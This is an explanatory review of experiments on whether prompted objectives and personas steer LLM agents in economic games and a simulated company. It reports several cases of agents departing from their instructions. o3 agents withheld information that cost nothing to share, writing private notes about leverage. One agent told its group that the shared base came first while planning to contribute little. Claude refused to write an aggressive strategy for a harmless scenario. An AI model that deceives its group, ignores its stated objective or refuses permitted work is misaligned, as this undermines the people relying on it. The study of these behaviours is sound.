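Changing the goal in the prompt can change an agent's choices almost completely. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas, pairs of agents prompted to be selfish never reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, while pairs prompted to be prosocial reached it in more than 99% of games. Prompts that drew finer distinctions, such as between social value orientation (SVO) angles, also usually moved behaviour in the intended direction, but by less predictable amounts.

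The earliest tests gave less clear results. In 2023, Phelps and Russell found that GPT-3.5 players generally cooperated more in altruistic roles than in selfish ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test the same year, SVO scores tended towards neutral values. Both tests used models that are now several generations old, so the 2026 experiments are a better guide.

### Maximising one's own payoff or the total

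Huang and colleagues compared their selfish and prosocial prompts with a default prompt that stated no objective, using one-round scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. For each game and prompt, each of five models played 30 scenarios five times each against a copy of itself given the same prompt. In the condition described here, the copies could not communicate or make a contract.

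The scenarios are stories with payoffs attached. In one, the agent advises the head of trust and safety at a company that rents out AI models. The company can enforce safeguards against fraud or relax them to grow faster, and its closest rival faces the same choice.

In the harder version of each game, players also choose how much effort to make. The company can back its safeguards with careful monitoring and human review, or treat them as a formality, and outsiders cannot see which it has done. The researchers added this choice because a contract cannot cover effort that nobody can observe. Each player then has four actions and a second way to take advantage of a partner, which is to cooperate with little effort while the partner does the work.

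Their recipe, applied to the reference prisoner's dilemma and multiplied by six to avoid fractions, gives the following payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Cooperate, high effort | Cooperate, low effort | Defect, high effort | Defect, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, high effort | 16, 16 | 13, 18 | −2, 28 | −2, 26 |
| Cooperate, low effort | 18, 13 | 12, 12 | −6, 28 | −6, 26 |
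| Defect, high effort | 28, −2 | 28, −6 | 4, 4 | 6, 2 |
| Defect, low effort | 26, −2 | 26, −6 | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The total payoff is highest, at 32, when both players cooperate with high effort. For a selfish player, defecting with high effort is the dominant strategy, and if both players do this, the total is 8.

Huang and colleagues report the results as "efficiency". The figures match a measure they define elsewhere as utilitarian accuracy, the percentage of games in which the pair reached the highest possible total. This measure gives no partial credit, so in the game above, a pair that earned 31 points because one player slacked would count as a failure, just as a pair that earned nothing would.

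| Model | Prisoner's dilemma: selfish | Default | Prosocial | Stag hunt: selfish | Default | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 44.0 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.0 | 2.0 | 98.7 | 8.0 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100.0 |
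| Average | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 | 15.1 | 28.1 | 100.0 |

With the prosocial prompt, all but 4 of the 750 prisoner's dilemmas and all of the stag hunts reached the highest total payoff. The effect is far too large to be noise, and it holds for every model.

The average of 9.2 for the default prompt comes almost entirely from GPT-4o. For the other four models, stating no objective in the prisoner's dilemma gave about the same result as a selfish prompt. The selfish prompt cut GPT-4o's efficiency from 44% to zero, so a stated objective can lower efficiency as well as raise it. In the simpler two-action version, GPT-4o cooperated in 75% of prisoner's dilemmas with no stated objective. Huang and colleagues attribute its unusual play to its being the only model of the five that doesn't reason before answering.

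In the stag hunt, the selfish prompt was less effective. If one agent hunts with high effort, a selfish partner does better by hunting with low effort, so high effort by both is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each agent hunts with high effort a third of the time and with low effort otherwise, so both work hard in one game in nine, or 11%. The average was close to this, at 15.1%, but both copies of Gemma worked hard in 56.7% of their games. The selfish prompt made Gemma less cooperative than it was by default, but not consistently selfish.

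The prosocial scores are close to perfect partly because the test was easy. In both games, high-effort cooperation gives the highest total whatever the other player does, so an agent maximising the total doesn't have to predict its partner's move. It doesn't have to balance the two players' payoffs precisely either. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with any weight from just over 0.4 up to 0.5 would make the same choices as one that maximised the total. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model would act on a stated weight of 0.45, or whether it would treat a weight of 0.3 differently.

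The stag hunts were also favourable ones, because Huang and colleagues discarded any game in which a player could lower the total payoff by switching from defection to cooperation. That rule excludes the earlier stag hunt in which two players who both hunt hare get 2 each. A prosocial prompt could leave a pair of agents stuck hunting hare in that game, and a score of 100% in the other stag hunts doesn't show otherwise.

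### Passing and stopping in the centipede game

Social value orientation (SVO) profiles describe degrees of concern between the two extremes. Saponara and colleagues tested whether models act on these profiles in the centipede game. Their version starts with a pot of 40 points, which grows by 40 at each step. A player who stops the game takes three-quarters of the pot and leaves a quarter for the other. If the second player passes at the sixth and last step, both get nothing in the "zero-end" game and 140 points each in the "fair-end" game.

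At the last step, a selfish player stops, because 180 points is more than either 0 or 140. Reasoning backwards, as in the repeated games discussed earlier, selfish players stop at the first step, where the first player gets 30 points and the second gets 10.

Concern for the other player can make passing worthwhile. If the first player passes and the second then stops, the first gets 20 points instead of 30, and the second gets 60 instead of 10. The first player loses 10 points and the second gains 50, so by the threshold formula passing is worthwhile if w is above 1/6. The table gives this threshold at each step for a player who expects the other to stop at the next one. It also gives the chance of stopping for a model with a selfish profile (0°) and for one with a score of 37°, one of the most common scores in the human sample. These chances are calculated from the curves that Saponara and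 colleagues fitted to their results.

| Step | Stopping pays the chooser, the other | w needed to pass | Zero-end, 0° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 0° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 0.17 | 33% | 14% | 31% | 12% |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 0.30 | 61% | 36% | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 0.36 | 79% | 50% | 78% | 35% |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 0.39 | 66% | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 0.41 | 87% | 76% | 81% | 44% |
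| 6 | 180, 60 | Zero-end: never; fair-end: 0.33 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 33% |

A higher SVO score made stopping less likely at every step except the last one of the zero-end game, where it made stopping slightly more likely. Passing at that step destroys both players' payoffs, so an agent that cares about the other player has an extra reason to stop. A model that merely associated "prosocial" with passing would have passed more often there too, so the result is some evidence that the models took the payoffs into account.

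The thresholds explain part of the remaining pattern. They rise through the first five steps, and the chance of stopping mostly rises too. Both drop at the last step of the fair-end game. Step 4 is an exception. A selfish profile should make stopping at least as likely there as at step 3, but stopping was less likely in both games, and the profiles had less effect there than at any other of the first five steps.

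These percentages combine eight models that behave very differently by default. In the fair-end game without a profile, GPT-5.1 passed at every step, while GPT-5.4 was almost certain to stop from the third step onwards. Many models kept much of their default behaviour after receiving a profile. The same profile can produce a cooperative agent with one model and a selfish one with another, so a developer who changes models should repeat the tests.

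The method also differs from ordinary play. As in their slider test, the researchers turned reasoning off, described each step separately, and read the model's probabilities, so no two agents played each other. An agent that reasons before it answers, or that has seen its partner pass twice in a real game, might respond differently to the same profile.

Saponara and colleagues mainly wanted to reproduce human behaviour. They had data from 164 people who had played the zero-end game and 162 who had played the fair-end game. They gave each model 56 SVO profiles taken from these participants, then averaged its answers, weighted by how common each profile was. In the zero-end game, the average gap between the models' and the participants' probabilities of stopping fell from 0.32 to 0.24, with an average reduction per model of 25%. In the fair-end game, it fell from 0.46 to 0.28, with an average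 reduction per model of 36%.

Even then, most models matched the human data poorly in the zero-end game. Only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini came closer to it than a player who tossed a coin at every step would have. The coin does well because the models are too predictable. If 40% of people stop at some step, a coin is off by 10 percentage points, while a model that always stops there is off by 60. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models beat the coin.

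But a model can match human play closely without following an objective. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people best in the fair-end game, even though it was one of the three models that mostly failed the comprehension test on the payoffs. People may also play in ways that don't follow from their own SVO scores. For someone who wants an agent to give a certain weight to others' payoffs, how its stopping changes as the score rises is therefore more relevant than how closely it matches people.

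### Spending on a shared base

SVO prompts had uneven effects in Port of Mars, a game much closer than a payoff table to the open-ended settings in which developers use agents. Five players share a base that starts with 100 points of health and loses 25 each round. Each player has ten coins a round to spend on restoring the base's health, at one point per coin, or on resources that help them earn points. If the base's health reaches zero, everybody loses. Covering the regular loss takes 5 coins from each player per round, and random events can do more damage.

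Slumbers and colleagues put five players in the same game, one for each of their SVO angles from −15° to 60°. All five ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. Spending on the base rose with the angle. The competitive player (−15°) spent about 3 coins a round, less than an equal share, and finished with an average of 10 points. The altruistic player (60°) spent about 7, more than an equal share, and finished with 4. The competitive player may have contributed only out of self-interest, because it would also lose if the base failed.

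Players could also use "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the base. The −15° player used 60% of the dirty cards available to it, compared with 20% for the 60° player, but use didn't fall steadily across the angles in between. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that a prosocial player can take the points and then make up for the damage by spending more coins on the base. If so, dirty-card use is a poor measure of concern for others, and the prompt may have worked as intended.

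Trait words produced a larger difference in spending than angles did. In a separate test, players described with words such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian" spent about a fifth as much on the base as players described as "generous" and "selfless". With angles, the −15° player spent a little under half as much as the 60° player. Trait words may be more familiar to the model, or they may describe more extreme characters than these angles do.

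The amount an agent spends also depends on things that aren't in the SVO prompt. When the researchers removed the planning meeting at the start of each round, spending fell at every SVO angle, though the drop was not statistically significant for the 15° and 30° players. The base survived in 71% of games, down from 81%. An agent's contribution in one version of a game is therefore a poor measure of how much weight it gives to others' payoffs, even if that weight is in its prompt as a number.

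An agent's talk is also not a reliable sign of its objective. In one game the −15° player, acting as leader, told the others that "the Port's health comes first" and then planned to put its own goals ahead of the base and contribute very little. This would be a good strategy for a competitive player if it could persuade the others to contribute. But it is weak evidence of deliberate deception, because a single call to the model wrote every player's lines in the discussion, and a separate call determined how each player would spend its coins.

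### Attitudes in repeated games

A prompt can influence a whole strategy as well as a single move. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the reference game. The prompts asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each of three prompt styles. GPT-4o turned them all into Python programs, which then played each other. This approach lets a developer read and test a program before using it.

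The word "aggressive" had a large effect. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent's attitude. Its cooperative strategies cooperated in almost every round with each other and in 37% of rounds with aggressive opponents. For the neutral strategies, the figures were 99% and 42%, so the word "cooperative" changed very little.

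Willis and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have trouble telling neutral and cooperative attitudes apart in this game, or their training may incline them to cooperate even when asked to be neutral. A third possible explanation is that cooperation in a repeated game can benefit even a selfish player. Both the neutral and the cooperative strategies tended to resemble tit for tat. Two agents that weigh others' payoffs quite differently could therefore write the same program, and any difference might appear only in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect.

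Telling a model to be "aggressive" is also a poor substitute for telling it to "maximise your own payoff". Against a cooperative opponent, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.09 points a round, while its cooperative ones earned 3.00. Aggression reduced the opponent's payoff further, to 1.55, so it would suit an agent trying to finish ahead of its opponent. Aggressive strategies earned more than cooperative ones only against other aggressive strategies, where they earned 1.81 points instead of 1.55.

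The way the researchers asked for a strategy also affected behaviour. When GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its aggressive strategies, they cooperated more and their payoff against cooperative opponents rose to 2.57, even though the attitude in the prompt was the same. In another style of prompt, the model first planned for a realistic scenario such as a trade negotiation. The researchers replaced one draft scenario, about academics sharing their findings, with a similar one about commercial engineering because Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for the original.

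Mistakes could undo the effect of a cooperative prompt. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being switched to the opposite one. Claude's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round with each other without this noise but 2.07 with it, as accidental defections led to more mutual defection. When Claude planned for a realistic scenario first, they earned 2.51 with the noise. An instruction to be cooperative doesn't specify how forgiving an agent should be, and in a noisy setting its forgiveness may decide whether cooperation lasts.

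Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens if people copy the attitudes that earn the most. They began with populations of 12 players and repeatedly replaced a random player with a copy of another, with higher-earning players more likely to be copied, until only one attitude was left. When GPT-4o's three attitudes started out equally common, the aggressive one took over in 14% of runs, well below the third expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, the aggressive attitude took over in 66% of runs, about what chance would give. Cooperative prompts therefore had no clear advantage in spreading through a mostly aggressive population.

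### Evidence on intermediate weights

A developer who wants w = 0.4 needs to know whether an agent will treat 0.4 differently from 0.3 and 0.5. The two experiments with SVO prompts provide the most relevant evidence, because Huang and colleagues prompted only the extremes, and the attitudes used by Willis and colleagues and the personas used by Abels and colleagues contained no numbers.

In the centipede game, the chance of stopping fell gradually as the SVO score rose, but this may not mean that individual models responded to degrees of concern, because the curves pool all eight models. If half the models switched from stopping to passing at 20° and the other half at 40°, the average would fall in two steps, and a fitted curve would smooth those steps into a slope. The researchers also fitted a type of curve that is smooth whatever the data.

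A second difficulty is that the profile's score of 37° fits any fixed weight from 0.34 to 0.47. The thresholds for passing at steps 3, 4 and 5 all lie inside that range, so an agent with this profile could stop or pass at any of these steps without contradicting its instructions. Stopping rates of around half at these steps may be due more to the ambiguity of the prompt than to errors by the models.

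It is also unclear whether the models used the numbers. In the centipede game, a model could rely on the listed choices or the label instead of the score. In Port of Mars, players with higher angles spent more on the base despite the misleading definition in their prompt, so the model presumably relied on the list of categories or on what it already knew about SVO. Two of the five angles, 0° and 15°, belong to the same category, so a consistent difference between those two players would be better evidence that the number itself matters than the large gap between −15° and 60°. Even then, the game is too complicated for anyone to calculate how many coins a 15° player should spend, so the results can show that the players are in the right order but not that any of them gives other players' payoffs the right weight.

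The four-action prisoner's dilemma would allow a stricter test. Suppose the prompt states a numerical weight, w, and adds that the other player has already cooperated with high effort. At w = 0.35, defecting with high effort scores 17.5 and cooperating with high effort scores 16, so the agent should defect. At w = 0.45, defecting scores 14.5 and cooperating still scores 16, so it should cooperate. An agent that treated both weights as a general request to be considerate would cooperate both times, and one that considered only its own payoff would defect both times.

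## Experiments in which behaviour departed from the stated objective

Agents don't always act on the objective in their prompt. In one experiment, agents running on OpenAI's o3 were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help each other without losing anything, yet they achieved 17% of what was possible. A clearer description of the game will help an agent that has misunderstood it, but not one that tends to keep what it has. A tester therefore has to change one part of the set-up at a time to find the cause.

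### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten agents, all running on the same model, in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as budgets and sales figures, and each agent starts with a share of them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. Finishing a task earns the agent $10,000 and brings a new task. Agents need pieces from each other for almost every task, and a public directory lists who holds what. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

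The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and gives it the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue", which for ten agents corresponds to w = 0.9. Sharing doesn't reduce the sender's payoff (g = 0), so the threshold g/(g + b) is zero, and an agent that puts any positive weight on the others' payoffs, even one far below 0.9, should share. A selfish agent has no direct reason to share or to refuse, because its own payoff is the same either way. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch between an instruction that favours sharing and a payoff that doesn't the instruction–utility gap.

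They compared the agents with a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it is complete. Collecting the pieces takes one round and submitting takes another, so ten copies of the program should finish about 200 tasks, and they averaged 204. Groups of o3 agents finished 34 and groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents finished 161. The o3 agents were still active, sending 29 messages for every finished task, compared with 3 for the Gemini agents.

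A group can do badly because its agents won't share, or because they fail to ask for what they need or to submit what they have finished. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the program made all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks finished as a percentage of the program's 204. Its last three columns show the effect of changes to the prompt or the payoffs.

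| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
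| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

o3 reached 95% when a program answered requests for it, so it was able to ask for information and submit tasks. Automating its requests instead didn't help, which suggests that the agents were failing to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, reaching 86% when the program made the requests but only 26% when the program answered them.

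However, automating requests does not test only whether agents are willing to share. Both o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did much worse with automated requests than when they made their own, although they were equally free to share in both cases. Some of the loss came from tasks that agents could have submitted but didn't. For example, o3-mini submitted 61% of its completable tasks, down from 95%. In every round the program sends a request for each missing piece to all its listed holders, and the number of messages may have distracted agents from their own tasks. The same problem affects the result for o3, which submitted only 43% of its completable tasks when requests were automated but all of them when replies were.

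The agents' notes give better evidence about motive. Every turn, each agent had to fill in a "private thoughts" field that the other agents couldn't see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes and 8% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. A model's notes may not reflect how it reached its decision, but o3's are consistent with its failure to share. Yadav and colleagues also put o3-mini in the unwilling group, but its notes don't support that conclusion. Only 0.1% of them contained these phrases, in a sample of runs where its groups averaged just 27 finished tasks.

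o3 agents may also have withheld some information because they misunderstood the game. One planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but an agent keeps any piece it sends. The example prompt in the paper instructs agents to "transfer" information and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy, although an agent could work this out from the lists of who holds what. Another o3 agent wrote that "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip", but a piece's value is the figure it contains, not a price. An agent that thinks it is giving away something valuable might reasonably ask for something in return, even if it cares about the group.

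The last three columns of the table help narrow down the cause. The explicit rules required agents to request everything they needed, send whatever others requested and submit tasks at once. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent. Limited visibility removed public system messages, the agent's own earlier notes and the board that showed every agent's revenue.

The bonus nearly tripled o3's total. It makes sharing profitable for the sender, so one would expect this result if o3 agents had been putting little weight on the group's revenue. But even with the bonus they answered only 69% of requests, so selfishness cannot be the whole explanation. For GPT-5-mini, the explicit rules worked better than the bonus, doubling its total. Yadav and colleagues describe such rules as a remedy for incompetence, but one of them is to send information to whoever asks, so the rules could also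 help an agent that hadn't realised its goal required sharing. Limited visibility doubled GPT-4.1-mini's total, though only from 6% to 12%. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with limited visibility, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop may have been due to chance.

To check for unwillingness, a tester can let an agent help others without reducing its own payoff, confirm that it knows this, and automate its other tasks. If the agent still refuses but starts to help for a small bonus, it is probably counting its own payoff. If a plain rule works as well as the bonus, the agent may not have understood what the objective required. The test group should be as large as the one the developer plans to deploy. Groups of twenty DeepSeek-R1 agents finished no more tasks in total than groups of ten, although the program's total nearly doubled.

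### Cooperating under a selfish objective

An agent can also be more cooperative than its instructions seem to call for. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) used a system prompt to instruct four models from 2024 to maximise their own cumulative payoff "over many rounds". Each model played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the same payoffs as the reference game. When they had to answer with one word, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while the smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

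Whether the larger models disobeyed is debatable. Two copies that always cooperate earn 150 points each over the 50 rounds, while two that always defect earn 50 each. The prompt doesn't say which round will be the last, so an agent has no obvious point at which to start defecting. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos judge play by its distance from mutual defection, the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. When Llama-3-70B reasoned before answering, it defected in nearly every round. This brought it close to that equilibrium but cut its payoff by about two-thirds, so by the prompt's standard it played worse than it had without reasoning.

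Concern for the other player probably does not explain the cooperation. The larger models soon defected when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defected. In the reference game, any weight on the other player's payoff that is large enough to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator also makes it cooperate with a defector, so a model acting on a fixed weight should have kept cooperating with Llama-3-8B.

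The names of the actions strongly affected how often the models cooperated. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the statement of the equilibrium from the prompt, then the name of the game, and then changed the payoffs while preserving the incentives. The larger models still cooperated in at least 89% of rounds. When the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. The payoffs and the number of rounds were the same, so a model that had been cooperating for its long-term payoff had no reason to change. The word "Cooperate" therefore accounted for at least part of the earlier cooperation.

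The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models, which process text in a series of layers. They converted the internal state after each layer into a provisional choice between two words. In Llama-3-8B, the provisional probability of cooperating rose to 95% near the end and dropped to 39% at the last layer. In Llama-3-70B, it rose to 97% and ended at 82%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this late rise a cooperative override. They tested other labels only in Llama-3-8B, where the override disappeared when the actions had neutral names. An earlier version of their measurements showed a stronger rise in the same model before instruction training, which suggests that this training didn't create the tendency.

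In a causal test on Llama-3-8B, the strength of one pattern of internal activity was set by hand at a single layer, just before the model answered. As the strength increased over 20 settings, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's text stayed fluent. This is good evidence that the pattern can control that model's choice.

The paper doesn't establish why the larger models cooperated, because the researchers ran the causal test only on Llama-3-8B, the one model that mostly defected. When they repeated the search for the pattern using new prompts, they found a nearly unrelated one that had much less control over the choice. They also claim that the final internal readings match how the models play when they reason first, but Llama-3-70B had the highest reading for cooperation and defected in almost every round in which it reasoned first.

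A developer can look for this kind of departure without access to a model's internals. The test protocol includes renaming the actions, which shows whether the model is responding to loaded words. If a model with a selfish prompt still cooperates when the actions have neutral names, the game lasts a single round and the other player's move is known, it is either giving weight to the other player's payoff or making a mistake.

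### Roles that outweigh payoffs

Developers often give an agent a role, such as buyer or regulator, as well as an objective. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested what happens when the two conflict. Four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each makes one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist, for example, chooses between polluting and clean production. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four to take the environmentally friendly action, and in the other 12 it is an equilibrium for none of them to take it. In one of those 12, about a debt crisis, polluting earns the industrialist at least 9.5 points whatever the others do, and clean production never earns it more than 3.

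The researchers varied whether the agents had a persona and whether they saw the full table of payoffs. The personas describe motives as well as jobs. The activist organises pressure for "ambitious climate action", while the industrialist prefers profit but worries about scandals. The next table shows how often the four agents together reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs. The models are small open models from 2023 and 2024.

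| Model | Polluting scenarios, persona | Polluting scenarios, no persona | Green scenarios, persona | Green scenarios, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

In the polluting scenarios, removing the personas raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-32B reached the equilibrium from 0% to 90%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs. The green scenarios cast some doubt on this. If removing the personas had made the agents attend to payoffs, they should have reached the equilibrium there too, but Qwen2.5-32B did so in only 17% of runs. Without a persona, the model may have favoured whatever looked selfish, which matched the equilibrium only in the polluting scenarios. Working out an equilibrium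 from a table of 16 outcomes with four payoffs each is also hard for models of this size.

The 0% scores are less extreme than they look, because a run counts as a success only if all four agents make the equilibrium choice. If the activist always campaigns, the score for the polluting scenarios is 0% even if the other three agents always follow their payoffs. When agents had personas and saw the payoffs in these scenarios, no run ended with all four taking the green action either, so some agents must have made the green choice while others didn't. In the published example of an industrialist in this condition, the agent pollutes and cites its payoffs of 14 and 15 as the reason.

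The comparison also changes the instructions along with the persona. Only agents without a persona got the instruction "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided". Agents that saw the payoffs also got an instruction to identify a Nash equilibrium, which those with personas had to reconcile with their role. An activist that campaigns even though this lowers its own payoff has arguably followed the more specific part of its prompt. Whether it has departed from the stated objective depends on which part the developer meant to take priority.

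One of the researchers' alternative prompts settles that question. It keeps the persona but adds "Primary objective: maximize your numerical payoff from the matrix" and tells agents to use the persona only for style. Developers would most want to know about this variant, but the main results combine it with the other wordings. In those results, changing the persona's wording produced an average of between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, and as many as five in some. This is good evidence that wording affects outcomes, but not that the added sentence makes agents follow their payoffs.

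To separate the effect of a role from that of an objective, a tester needs four versions of the prompt: one with neither, one with only the role, one with only the objective, and one with both. By recording each agent's choice, and not just whether the group reached an equilibrium, the tester can see which roles cause agents to depart from the objective. In a deployed system, the simplest precaution is to leave motives out of the personas and state them only in the objective.

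### Changes that should make no difference

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number shouldn't change how an agent plays, as the test protocol assumes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this held for five commercial models released in 2025 and 2026. Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, with payoffs as penalties to minimise. If both players cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. A lone defector got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

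They also gave each agent a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and ran the game in five languages, for a total of 10,000 games. The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates among the ten scales. It also shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. A negative number means agents cooperated more with the selfish persona.

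| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −13.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

The scale changed every model's behaviour, Grok's most of all, and most of the change came at factors of 1 or below. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less, so an average across the models would have hidden much of the effect.

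Ordinary errors could produce some sensitivity to scale, but they don't explain Grok's behaviour. Under the logit rule with a fixed precision, smaller payoffs make an agent's choices more random, so its cooperation rate should approach 50% at the smallest scales, where Grok mostly defected. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano also don't fit the explanation that a model attaches a fixed value to loyalty, which the story might encourage. Because that value wouldn't shrink with the penalties, cooperation should be highest at the smallest scales, but both models showed the opposite pattern. Han and colleagues also suggest that models may handle decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment couldn't separate the possible causes.

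The persona results are more worrying for a developer. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so at the larger scales too. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would behave this way while trying to follow its persona, although the study doesn't test for this mistake. A selfish agent would choose the action that the researchers count as cooperating, because it always brings that agent the larger number, 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. A cooperative agent would choose the other action, because it always gives the two players a larger total, 12 instead of 10 or 10 instead of 4.

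The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easier because they list the payoffs as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. This wording cannot account for the sensitivity to scale, because four of the five models were most sensitive in English. The mistake also doesn't by itself explain why Claude and Gemini reversed their response to the persona only when the numbers were small. Han and colleagues checked that they had scored the games correctly, but they didn't check whether the models understood them. Asking each model which outcome it would prefer for itself, at every scale, would show whether it treated larger penalties as worse.

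The persona also conflicts with the objective, as in Phelps and Russell's experiment, because an agent told to be cooperative still has to minimise its own penalty. This conflict is the same at every scale, so it cannot on its own explain why the personas had opposite effects at small and large scales.

The rescaling step in the test protocol should include payoffs below 1, such as fractions of a dollar, if the deployed agent will handle them. If the fitted weight changes with the scale, the developer can convert payoffs to whole numbers of a familiar size before giving them to the agent, and use the same units everywhere.

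### Ambiguous prompts and weaker models

A defender of prompting could blame the experimenters for many of these results. That argument is strongest for the persona experiments, where the agents had a role to play as well as a payoff to consider, and for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation raised an agent's own payoff. It is weaker for the shared-information experiment, because Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79% of the possible total with the same prompt as every other model, including the unclear word "transfer". The ambiguity may explain why some agents went wrong, but a developer cannot count on a model to interpret an ambiguous prompt as intended.

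More capable models may not follow their instructions more reliably. Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.16) between a model's general ability, measured by its rating on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and the total its agents achieved. They tested only eight models, all from 2025, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. But the more capable model isn't always the safer choice, since o3 did far worse than o3-mini with the same prompt.

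Newer models have done well in simpler settings, such as Huang and colleagues' one-round games, but this is weak evidence about how they would do in the simulated company. Agents in the games only had to choose among four actions, while agents in the company had to read messages, keep track of who needed what and act on it for 20 rounds.

The study of payoff scales is the best evidence here that newer models still have some of these problems. Three of its five models are small, inexpensive versions, so its results may not apply to the largest models from the same companies. The results are still relevant to developers who run many agents at once, because those developers have a strong reason to use inexpensive models.

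## Groups in which some agents are selfish

Most experiments so far gave every agent in a game the same kind of instruction. In practice, a developer often controls only one of the agents, and other developers may have told theirs to maximise their own payoffs. An agent can then follow a prosocial prompt perfectly and still do badly, because a fixed weight on others' payoffs stays the same however the others behave.

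### Exploitation and reciprocity

In the reference prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a weight above 0.4 cooperates whatever its partner does. A selfish partner therefore defects and earns 5 points each round while the agent earns nothing, which makes the score 30 to 0 after six rounds. An agent with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 does the opposite of reciprocating, because it defects if its partner cooperates and cooperates if its partner defects.

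A developer could make the weight conditional instead. Here is an untested example:

> In the first round, and after any round in which the other player cooperated, maximise 0.55 × your points + 0.45 × the other player's points for this round. After a round in which the other player defected, maximise your own points for this round.

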